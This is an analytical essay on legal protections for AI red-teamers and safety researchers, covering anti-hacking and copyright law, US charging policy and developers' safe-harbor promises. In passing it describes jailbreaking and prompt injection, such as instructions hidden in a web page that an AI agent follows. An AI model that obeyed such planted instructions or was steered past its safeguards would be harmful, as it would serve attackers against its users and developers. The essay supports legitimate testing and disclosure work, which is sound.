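# Professional codes and credentials as conditions of legal protection for AI safety researchers and red-teamers

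## Who tests AI systems, what legal risks they run and how protection can be conditioned

AI companies, universities and members of the public test AI systems by trying to make them fail. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means acting as an adversary would in order to find flaws before others exploit them. A tester may get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent (a program that takes actions for its user) follows them. Testers can lose an account or a job for doing this, and in principle they can be sued or prosecuted. Lawmakers and companies have responded with safe harbors, which are promises or rules that shield people who meet stated conditions from legal action or penalties. Some would protect only people who have a recognised credential or belong to a professional body, while others would protect anyone who tests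 carefully and in good faith.

### Four kinds of tester

Employees of the developer test a system with the employer's permission and have deeper access than outsiders. Contract evaluators are outsiders, but the developer chooses them and gives them access, as OpenAI does in the programme it describes in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Academics mostly test released products, with a university's backing and the aim of publishing. Unaffiliated people also test released products: hobbyists, freelancers, security researchers working in their own time, and customers who notice something odd and investigate it. A third-party evaluator is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests its system, invited or not, so the term covers all these groups except employees.

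Unaffiliated testers have found flaws in AI systems. For example, the artist Reid Southen, working with the scientist Gary Marcus, found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. Midjourney gave no refunds, and the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. The paper asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers.

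Testers who have a developer's permission tend to be less independent of it. Employees and contractors are the safest legally, but outsiders have the most reason to discount their findings. Longpre and colleagues point to well-known conflicts of interest when a company picks its own auditors, and they describe companies' reports on internal red-teaming as largely irreproducible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third-party evaluation partly because the evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, but acknowledges that they still need the developer's permission.

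### How testing AI differs from testing ordinary software

Ordinary security testing usually looks for ways an outsider could break in, for example to read a database or take over a machine. In AI testing, the flaw is often a harmful output that testers can get without breaking into anything, such as a recipe for a poison, a wrong dose or a hiring recommendation that depends on an applicant's race. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, says AI red teams examine safety, accuracy and discrimination, among other things. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, it warns that the legal protections for security research may not cover such work.

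AI testers also depend more on the developer for access. A researcher who wants to test a router can buy one and take it apart, and *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) explains that work on one's own devices generally does not violate the main US anti-hacking statute. Most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, so the tester needs an account, which the developer can close. The outputs are also private, unlike most posts on a social network. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), treats this as an extra obstacle to outside scrutiny. Models that anyone can download are the exception, and Longpre and colleagues attribute the popularity of Meta's Llama models among red-teamers to the fact that researchers could run them locally without having their accounts terminated.

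Testing often breaches the usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits, but do not define how this differs from unsolicited safety testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the product's guardrails without the company's prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking (using crafted prompts to defeat a model's safety training) and prompt injection (feeding a model instructions that override the ones it should follow) as examples. A tester who follows either policy strictly therefore needs permission to run the attacks that a malicious user would run.

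### The legal risks

Account suspension comes fastest, because the company doesn't need to go to court. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, and it forbids banned users to return under another account. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access, though users can appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The cause of a ban can be hard to establish. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". Log4j had recently posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and denied having used OpenAI's tools to look for flaws. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which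 activity triggered the ban, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* in the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức.

A tester who breaks the usage policy has usually also broken a contract, and the company can sue for money or for an order to stop. This liability is civil, so it cannot lead to prison or a criminal record, but it covers much ordinary research. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, studied the experiences of 36 researchers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who discussed 130 projects and incidents, and of 8 professionals who support such researchers. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that participants named contract law far more often than any other source of risk, including the anti-hacking statutes. Participants also mentioned defamation claims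 over unflattering findings. The study is qualitative and covers computer science research at large, so the ranking is only a rough guide for AI testing.

The main computer-access laws here, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act, punish entering a computer without permission. The American act carries both civil and criminal liability, so either the company or a prosecutor can bring a case. How far it covers AI testing is unsettled. Someone who types prompts into a valid account has permission to use the system, and Park and Albert explain that since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, using authorised access for an unauthorised purpose is generally not a violation. However, some courts have treated a breach of contract together with a cease-and-desist letter as a sign that the user lacked authorisation. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate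 the CFAA?*, examine whether different types of prompt injection violate the act.

The same statute can also apply to developers, because an agent under test may reach someone else's computers. The US law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advises companies that reduce safety controls for a test to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. This record can be an effective defence against an accusation of recklessness.

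Anti-circumvention law, which in the United States is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, but according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the section probably still prohibits breaking encryption for good-faith AI research that has some other purpose. On that reading, a researcher who bypasses a lock to look for bias would have less legal protection than one who bypasses the same lock, with the same care, to look for a security hole.

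Some outputs are criminal to make or possess, even when the developer consents to the testing. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. The UK prohibits it in all contexts, including when the images are AI-generated. The government's AI Security Institute explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have therefore had to use indirect methods to judge whether a model would produce it. OpenAI describes the same obstacle in the United States, even for simulated material, in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

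The risk of dismissal falls mainly on employees who press a finding that their employer would prefer to keep quiet. A contractor who does the same may not get the next contract. University researchers can also lose their posts. One participant told Pisaniello and colleagues about a university that, under political pressure, shut entire research programmes and laid off researchers.

### Forms of protection

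No single measure covers all these risks. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to find or fix flaws, is designed to avoid harm, and produces results used mainly to improve safety or security. Park and Albert call the policy promising but stress that it does not bind courts. It also does not stop a private company from suing.

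Legislators can write protection into the law itself. An exemption takes the research outside the prohibition. A statutory defence protects testers less, because it leaves the prohibition in place and only gives a person charged with an offence a ground for acquittal. A tester who relies on one can still be arrested and tried. Both bind the courts, but each applies only to the law that contains it. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing in its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that such state exemptions give no protection from stricter federal law.

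A company can promise not to sue testers (a legal safe harbor) or not to suspend or restrict their accounts (a technical safe harbor). In January 2026, HackerOne launched a shared framework for promises of authorisation and legal protection in AI testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Such promises address the risks that testers meet most often, but they do not bind prosecutors or third parties with their own grievances.

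A ban on retaliation forbids employers from dismissing or punishing workers for reporting a problem, so it does little for a tester who never worked for the developer.

### Kinds of condition, and when someone checks them

Each of these protections can come with conditions attached, and a single rule may combine several.

| Kind of condition | What the tester has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
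| Status | A fact about who the tester is | A qualification, university affiliation, nationality or official designation |
| Enforceable code | Submission to a code of ethics whose breach can lead to discipline | Membership of a body that can expel members or withdraw their title |
| Conduct | Care in how the tester does the work | Limiting harm, deleting other people's data, stopping at proof of the flaw |
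| Disclosure route | A report to the right people in the right order | Coordinated disclosure: telling those who can fix the flaw privately, then publishing after an agreed or fixed time, often 90 days |
| Evaluation standard | Work that follows a published method | A set procedure for designing, running and reporting the test |

Accreditation, an authorised body's formal recognition that a person or organisation meets its standard, is one way to prove status. An enforceable code belongs in two rows of the table because it governs members' behaviour and membership is itself a fact about the tester. A member who breaks the code can lose that membership.

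Conditions based on conduct and conditions based on professional status can protect different people. In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist suspects that a popular chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice for children. She tests it from her own account with made-up patients, stops once she has reproduced the error, tells the developer privately and waits 90 days before publishing. A rule that protects careful conduct would cover her, but a rule that protects only accredited security professionals would not. An accredited consultant who posted the same prompts online on the first day would still meet the status condition.

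Timing also matters, because an official or a company can check a researcher's status and review a research plan before the work begins, but can judge actual conduct only afterwards. OpenAI checks beforehand when it grants exceptions to particular partners, looking at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Anthropic lets users doing certain cybersecurity and life-science work apply for adjusted safeguards through its programmes, subject to eligibility criteria. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, instead proposed judging conduct afterwards, under a legislative safe harbor for journalists and researchers who study social media platforms. It would protect projects that respect users' privacy, whoever carries them out, and the researcher would have to justify the work in court if someone challenged it.

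Advance review tells testers whether they are protected before they go ahead, but it needs a gatekeeper, who may be slow, biased or the company under test. Judging testers afterwards leaves protection available to the pharmacist, though she can't be sure she has it until someone rules on her case. Longpre and colleagues would have good faith judged afterwards for the promise not to sue, but they concede that protection from account suspension may need advance review, because developers struggle to tell legitimate researchers from malicious users.

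In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had closed accounts used for research on dangerous pathogens in five cases where it suspected users of having links to a government or military in a banned country, or of deliberately hiding their location or identity. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* reports that the company had found no concrete instance of a scientist pursuing a nefarious purpose and accepted that the work might have been beneficial. These users were not safety testers, but the episode suggests that companies rely on status because affiliation and location are easier to check than intent.

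### Three yardsticks

A finding is credible to the extent that people who do not know the tester have reason to believe it. A credential may be evidence of competence, but it cannot show that the tester is independent of the developer or that the result still holds. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* cautions that developers often change a system after the test, so the findings may no longer describe the version in use. A dated record of the prompts and the model version addresses this problem better than a credential does.

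Accountability means that someone can penalize a tester who causes harm, fabricates a result or leaks dangerous material. This matters because red-teaming can produce information that enables misuse. A credential adds little without a disciplinary procedure, such as one that lets a professional body expel a member. A court or a company could also withdraw protection from a tester who broke the rules.

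A chilling effect occurs when people leave lawful and useful work undone, or findings unpublished, because they fear legal or practical reprisal. Any condition that some willing testers cannot meet risks adding to this effect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* puts the number of people willing to evaluate AI risks in the thousands, far more than developers employ or hire to do so. The chilling effect is the hardest of the three to measure. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their account of it relies on researchers who went ahead and leaves out those whom the risk had already deterred.

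## United States law: from trained researchers to good-faith conduct

Section 1201(g) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, protects people who break encryption for research and counts professional training and employment in their favour. In 2015 the Copyright Office recommended an exemption for people who look for security flaws, with conditions only on how they work. The Justice Department adopted the Copyright Office's definition of good faith for criminal cases in 2022. In 2024, people who test AI systems asked for their own exemption but did not get it.

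### Section 1201(g) and the trained researcher

Cryptographers test encryption by trying to break it, so a ban on bypassing technical locks threatened their ordinary work. Section 1201(g) lets them continue on four conditions. They must have obtained their copy of the locked work lawfully, and breaking the lock must be necessary for the research. They must have made a good-faith effort to get permission first, though the act doesn't require the owner to agree. Their research must not infringe copyright or violate any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

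A U.S. Copyright Office study of the law quotes three factors that Congress added for courts to consider when deciding whether a person qualifies. The first is how the researcher shared the findings, and whether this advanced knowledge of encryption or made infringement and security breaches easier. The second is whether the person is "engaged in a legitimate course of study", works in the field, or is "appropriately trained or experienced" in it. The third is whether and when the researcher notified the copyright owner of the findings.

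Training therefore helps a researcher's case but isn't required. The list of factors is not exhaustive and Congress gave them no weights, so a self-taught cryptographer could qualify even if a professor did not. Researchers could have known little in advance about how the status factor would apply. A 2002 slide in the archive of USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, summarises it as "Ph.D., job?"

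The act has a separate exemption for security testing, section 1201(j). This exemption does not list training as a factor, but it requires testers to have authorisation from the computer's owner or operator. It therefore covers an invited consultant but not someone who tests another person's system uninvited.

### Felten's dispute with the recording industry

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack several technologies it was considering for protecting digital music. Most were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording so that players can recognise and restrict copies. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. The organisers' software reported whether each attack had worked, and by that measure the team defeated all four watermarks.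 The researchers gave up any claim to the prize money because accepting it would have meant keeping their methods confidential.

They planned to present a paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. That month an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, who was also an officer of the music initiative, wrote to Felten warning that publication could expose the team to legal action under the 1998 act. The researchers withdrew the paper. In June they sued for a ruling that they were free to publish, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The industry then said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at a USENIX conference in August. A federal judge dismissed the case in November because the dispute was no longer live, so no court ruled on whether section 1201(g) covered the work.

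The researchers could easily have met the training factor, since they were academic and industrial researchers working in their own field. Their credentials did not prevent the threat, because a court would have considered them only after someone sued. It was also doubtful that the exemption covered watermarks, because the act defines encryption technology as scrambling and descrambling information, and a watermark hides a signal without scrambling anything. Qualified researchers gain little from meeting a condition on status when the exemption protects such a narrow range of activity.

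The credentials also mattered little to the credibility of the findings, because the organisers' own software had already given outsiders reason to believe the attacks worked.

### The security-research exemption

Congress had left a way to add exemptions without new legislation. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which uses of copyrighted works to exempt, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Code requires the Librarian to examine, among other things, the ban's effect on teaching, scholarship and research. An exemption lasts until the next round. It covers breaking a lock but not supplying lock-breaking tools to others, which the act forbids separately.

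The first exemptions for security work were narrow. In 2006 the Librarian exempted research on music CDs whose copy protection endangered buyers' computers, after Sony BMG had sold millions of such discs. A similar exemption for video games followed in 2010. Academics asked for a general exemption in the round that ended in 2015. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the exemptions built into the act were too unclear and narrow, and that the risk of serious liability would deter research.

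The U.S. Copyright Office (2015) published a rule that set no conditions on researchers' study, employment or training. Officials instead limited which devices researchers could test and the setting in which they could test them. They also delayed most of the exemption by a year so that the agencies responsible for cars, medical devices and other regulated products could respond. It then took researchers two further rounds of rulemaking to get the limits removed.

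| Condition | 2015 | 2018 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and certain medical devices not used for patients | Any type | Any type |
| Right to use it | The researcher acquired the device lawfully | The researcher acquired it lawfully, or the owner or operator of the computer gave permission | Unchanged |
| Setting | A controlled environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | Unchanged |
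| Other laws | The research must not break any | The research must not break any | No longer a condition |
| Purpose | Solely good-faith security research | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Felten and the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman were among those who asked for the 2018 changes. Supporters argued that the device list left out equipment that companies and public bodies depend on. They also feared that the word "controlled" would rule out testing a system where it normally operates. The U.S. Copyright Office (2018) dropped both limits.

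The exemption also required researchers to comply with other laws, so a researcher who broke an unrelated rule, perhaps without knowing it, would lose the exemption and face a copyright claim as well. The reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was uncertain, which made the exemption uncertain too. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), the Register recommended replacing the condition with a notice that the exemption is no defence under other laws. Researchers still have to obey those laws, but breaking one no longer removes the copyright exemption.

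The exemption kept the word "solely". The code-hosting company GitHub objected in *FUD chills* (2021) that developers use the same automated tools for security testing and quality control, and could fall outside the exemption by doing both at once. The objection applies with some force to AI testing, where one set of prompts may reveal a security hole, a factual error and a racial bias.

### What good faith means

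The exemption defines good-faith security research by the purpose of the testing, care to avoid harm, and use of the results mainly for security or safety. The Justice Department later adopted the same three criteria. The exemption also forbids researchers to handle the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

An amateur can meet all of these requirements. The definition also does not require researchers to notify the manufacturer, so it omits both the training and notice factors from section 1201(g). A researcher who immediately published a working attack would not automatically lose protection, though a court might doubt that the main aim was security.

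The courts hold researchers accountable. A researcher who falls outside the definition loses the exemption, and the copyright owner can sue for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private gain. The threat of liability can deter recklessness, but it does not apply to a tester who works carefully and then exaggerates the result. The definition does not require accuracy, so readers have to judge the finding on its evidence.

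### The Justice Department's charging policy

Until 2022 a researcher could satisfy the copyright exemption and still risk a federal hacking charge for the same work. The Department of Justice's charging policy of May 2022 reduced that risk by adopting the exemption's definition almost word for word, with changes to suit a hacking law. The department replaced the Copyright Office's reference to a computer program with a reference to accessing a computer, and it required the manner of working, rather than the environment, to be designed to avoid harm. It also extended the definition to online services and left out the part about copyright infringement.

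The department's announcement, as reprinted by Legal News (2022), requires prosecutors to consult the department's specialist computer-crime section before bringing any charge under the act. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases get approval. The announcement also gives extortion as an example of bad faith, so calling the work research does not protect someone who looks for flaws in order to demand money from the owners.

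The policy also matters to people who test AI systems through ordinary accounts. The department said that violating a website's terms of service does not by itself justify federal charges, giving the example of embellishing a dating profile. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, notes that the department stressed technical barriers as well as contractual limits in deciding when access exceeds authorisation. A tester who enters forbidden prompts therefore has less to fear from prosecutors than one who gets past a login to read other customers' conversations. A model's safety training is harder to classify, because it is a technical measure but controls what the model will produce rather than who may use it.

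Companies can still bring civil claims under the same act, usually after showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) points out that state anti-hacking laws, some broader than the federal one, also remain in force. A state prosecutor could still charge a tester who meets every part of the federal definition.

The department can also change the policy without congressional approval. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so if the department reversed the policy, a researcher could be charged for work that the policy covered at the time. The department now keeps its 2022 announcement in a web archive, under a notice that the information may be outdated. Archiving the announcement does not withdraw the policy, but a researcher would need to check the department's current manual for prosecutors before relying on the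 policy.

Other guidance may change what counts as permission. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, reported in August that the Justice and Homeland Security departments were due to release operating procedures on 11 October under a 2026 memorandum. It predicted that courts would cite any wording in them about "authorized" access when they next interpret the hacking law.

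### The 2024 refusal to exempt AI research

Much AI testing doesn't fit the description of security research, so researchers asked the Copyright Office for a new exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) describes the original petition, which concerned research into bias in generative AI. During the proceedings, the proposal expanded to cover research on "trustworthiness". According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this would have included research on outputs that are biased or sexually explicit, or that infringe copyright.

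Supporters wanted to keep the good-faith test but cover more kinds of research. In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the industry group Hacking Policy Council and academics including Shayne Longpre backed an exemption "not limited to security or safety". They did not ask the Office to restrict it to accredited people. HackerOne and Senator Mark Warner also supported the proposal. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes Warner's letter, which calls research into bias and other harmful outputs "essential to ensuring public safety and equity".

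The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register in these proceedings, favoured an exemption, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in support of protecting good-faith research on harmful AI outputs. Representatives of film, music and game companies also took part in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), as did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Such groups have an interest in keeping exemptions narrow, because people can use researchers' techniques to copy their works.

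The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. Perlmutter acknowledged that trustworthy AI matters but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201, so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns" (the rule, quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

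The Copyright Office's reasoning helped testers more than its decision did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the reasoning good news because the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. A crafted prompt may lead a model to ignore its safety training, but it does not usually bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Breaching the terms of service is a matter of contract, which a copyright exemption would not change.

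HackerOne says the ruling reduced the legal risk but gave researchers less protection than they had requested. Both points seem right. The Office's reading makes a copyright claim over prompts much less likely to succeed, but a court hearing a private lawsuit can disagree with it. An exemption would have given firmer protection, and it would also have covered researchers who do need to bypass access controls.

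The existing exemption may not fit a hosted model, even when the tester is looking for a security flaw. It covers work on a device that the tester acquired lawfully, or on someone else's computer with the permission of its owner or operator. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home can rely on the first condition. Someone who bypasses a lock on a developer's servers needs the developer's permission, which an uninvited tester lacks. Private promises such as HackerOne's 2026 framework are meant to supply that permission.

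### The 2026–27 round

The security-research exemption will probably remain in force until 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Register reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one, for medical device repair. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

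Blaze and Bellovin (2026), two computer scientists who helped to win the security exemption in 2015, requested its renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. They report that one of them had received threats of litigation over research on voting systems during the previous three years, and that they know of software companies that threatened journalists who covered security research. They say the Voting Village, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants test voting equipment, depends on the exemption. They have an interest in the renewal and do not name the companies, but they made the statement under penalty of perjury. The exemption seems to have made such work possible without stopping the threats.

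There is less sign of a second attempt to win an exemption for AI research. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported that GitHub was asking developers which issues to raise in this round, and mentioned the failed AI petition. The deadline for new petitions was 24 August. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted the proposals into ten classes. The classes Gayed mentions concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none of these is about testing AI. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027. Unless one of the other classes covers it, AI trustworthiness research could not gain an exemption through this process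 before October 2030.

Two other exemptions in the same regulation still depend on status. They cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, and apply only to researchers affiliated with nonprofit universities and to students or staff working at their direction. Gayed reports that the Office has confirmed that these researchers may break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. They have no exemption, however, for breaking a lock to test whether a finished model is biased.

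## Company promises not to sue or suspend good-faith testers

Software companies that welcome outside testers usually publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells people what they may test and how to report flaws. Many also promise not to sue anyone who follows the policy. In 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues asked AI developers to extend that promise to people who test how a model behaves, and to stop closing their accounts. OpenAI changed its policy after seeing a draft, and HackerOne later wrote a standard promise that its customers can adopt.

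### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues thought developers might use hacking law against people who had only typed prompts. OpenAI had already made a similar accusation in court when it tried to get *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Under the proposal, a developer would make four legal promises to researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against a researcher for bypassing technical locks. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, which would remove the main ground for a hacking claim. It would waive, for that research only, any terms of use that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was good-faith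 research.

Most of this approach came from ordinary security testing. The disclose.io project offers companies a standard clause, *Safe Harbor*, that already deals with hacking law, anti-circumvention law and terms of service. Longpre and colleagues wanted their 2024 draft to widen what researchers could test. Security promises cover ways of breaking into a system, whereas the draft would cover any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or abusive imagery. The disclose.io clause also protects researchers who break the policy by accident and in good faith, while the draft protects only those who comply.

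A developer that promises not to sue could still suspend a researcher's account, so it would also make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricted, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. "All reasonable efforts" is a weaker commitment than the unqualified promise not to sue. Developers rely partly on automated systems to find misuse, and a request for weapon-making instructions looks much the same whoever sends it.

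In return, researchers would accept conditions that someone with no degree or employer could meet. They would test only the systems covered by the policy and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would break the law. They would not disrupt systems, destroy data or degrade the service for other users. Researchers who came across other people's data would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

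Company promises do not bind prosecutors, so Longpre and colleagues also asked governments to protect red-teaming that produces illegal outputs, either by statute or through a policy like the Justice Department's.

### Who decides whether a tester acted in good faith

Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers justify their work only if someone challenges it, so developers would not have to vet anyone in advance. They took this approach from the Knight Institute's proposal for research on social media. They argue that it would not help malicious users, because anyone who extracts dangerous instructions and uses them has broken the law or the disclosure rules and would not be protected. The argument works well for lawsuits, because by the time a case reaches court there is usually evidence of what the tester did with the output.

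In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argued that companies should not have this "sole discretion", and considered this the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A company with this power is judging people whose findings may embarrass it, and researchers cannot know beforehand how it will decide. Companies have a reason to want the final decision, since they may need to act quickly against someone demanding money. But a company can list extortion in its policy as conduct that forfeits protection, and leave a court to decide whether it took place.

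Decisions about suspending accounts are harder to postpone, because the developer must respond while the prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities, government bodies or nonprofits could vouch for researchers. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for academics who wanted to study Meta's user data. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, choose the researchers and be responsible for any misuse that the developer traced to those keys.

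Under one proposal, a developer could combine vouching with appeals. Researchers would register before starting, giving their names, evidence of their affiliation, the forbidden topics they planned to test and a timetable. If the developer's systems flagged an unregistered account, the developer could suspend it. If the account was registered, the developer would check whether it belonged to a recognised research institution, whether the prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

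This part of the proposal makes protection depend on status again. The hospital pharmacist in the earlier example could register a plan and keep to it, but she would fail the affiliation check unless her hospital or a nonprofit agreed to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues accepted this drawback partly because developers' own access programmes seemed worse. Many researchers believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, and some applicants never heard back. A university is also a gatekeeper, but it has less reason to favour researchers who flatter the developer.

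They recognised that vouching would achieve little if developers chose only a few partners. They suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, should help select the partners, and that these should include nonprofits such as EleutherAI. For developers unwilling to share control over access, they proposed published selection criteria, guaranteed replies and open appeals. They expected their registration scheme to exclude the vast majority of malicious users, but they had not tried it and called for more evidence on the trade-offs.

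### What developers promised in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024.

| Developer | Promise not to sue | Reasons given when it enforced its usage policy | Appeal after enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
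| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
| Cohere | None, but its usage policy allowed adversarial testing if testers reported violations immediately | No | None found |
| Google | None found | Some | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | No | Yes |

OpenAI had added the two kinds of model research to its promise in late January, after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues rated that promise the closest to a full legal safe harbor, though they thought it was still unclear which activities it protected. Cohere offered nearly the same protection through its usage policy, which permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks, so a tester who reported the results properly would not have broken the contract.

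### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in the company's "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow it. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if they do. This gives careful researchers some reassurance, but "generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith.

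The policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites, applications and other internet-facing systems. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. It therefore makes no promise to the people for whom Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal, however carefully those people work. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but a person who sends one may be giving the company evidence that they broke its usage policy.

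Most of Anthropic's conditions concern conduct. Researchers must exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove that it exists, must not keep any data, and must not attach demands to their reports. Two conditions reach further:

- Researchers must not appear on a sanctions list or live in a country that the US government has sanctioned. This is a status condition, and a careful tester in such a country cannot meet it by working more carefully.
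- Researchers must comply with all applicable laws at all times. The Copyright Office dropped a similar condition from its security-research exemption in 2021.

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and says it asks only to coordinate the timing. However, researchers must wait for written notice from the company before telling anyone else, and the policy sets no date after which they may publish without it. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, includes a 90-day period that limits how long a developer can delay bad news.

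Anthropic runs a separate programme, with narrower access, for testers of the model itself. It pays up to $35,000 for each new "universal" jailbreak, a technique that defeats its safeguards across many harmful questions. Anthropic sends accepted participants a set of biological questions and judges the answers by its own criteria. The public can also report universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats through Anthropic's online form. These channels make it easier to report a dangerous flaw but do little for someone studying racial bias or bad medical advice.

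### What OpenAI promises now

OpenAI has opened more of its products to outside testers while tightening its general terms. In July 2024, its bounty rules promised safe harbor for vulnerability research that followed its guidelines. OpenAI said the rules helped it distinguish good-faith hacking from malicious attacks. On its current disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers and refers them to the bounty program for detailed rules. It also requires anyone who reports a security incident to share the information unconditionally.

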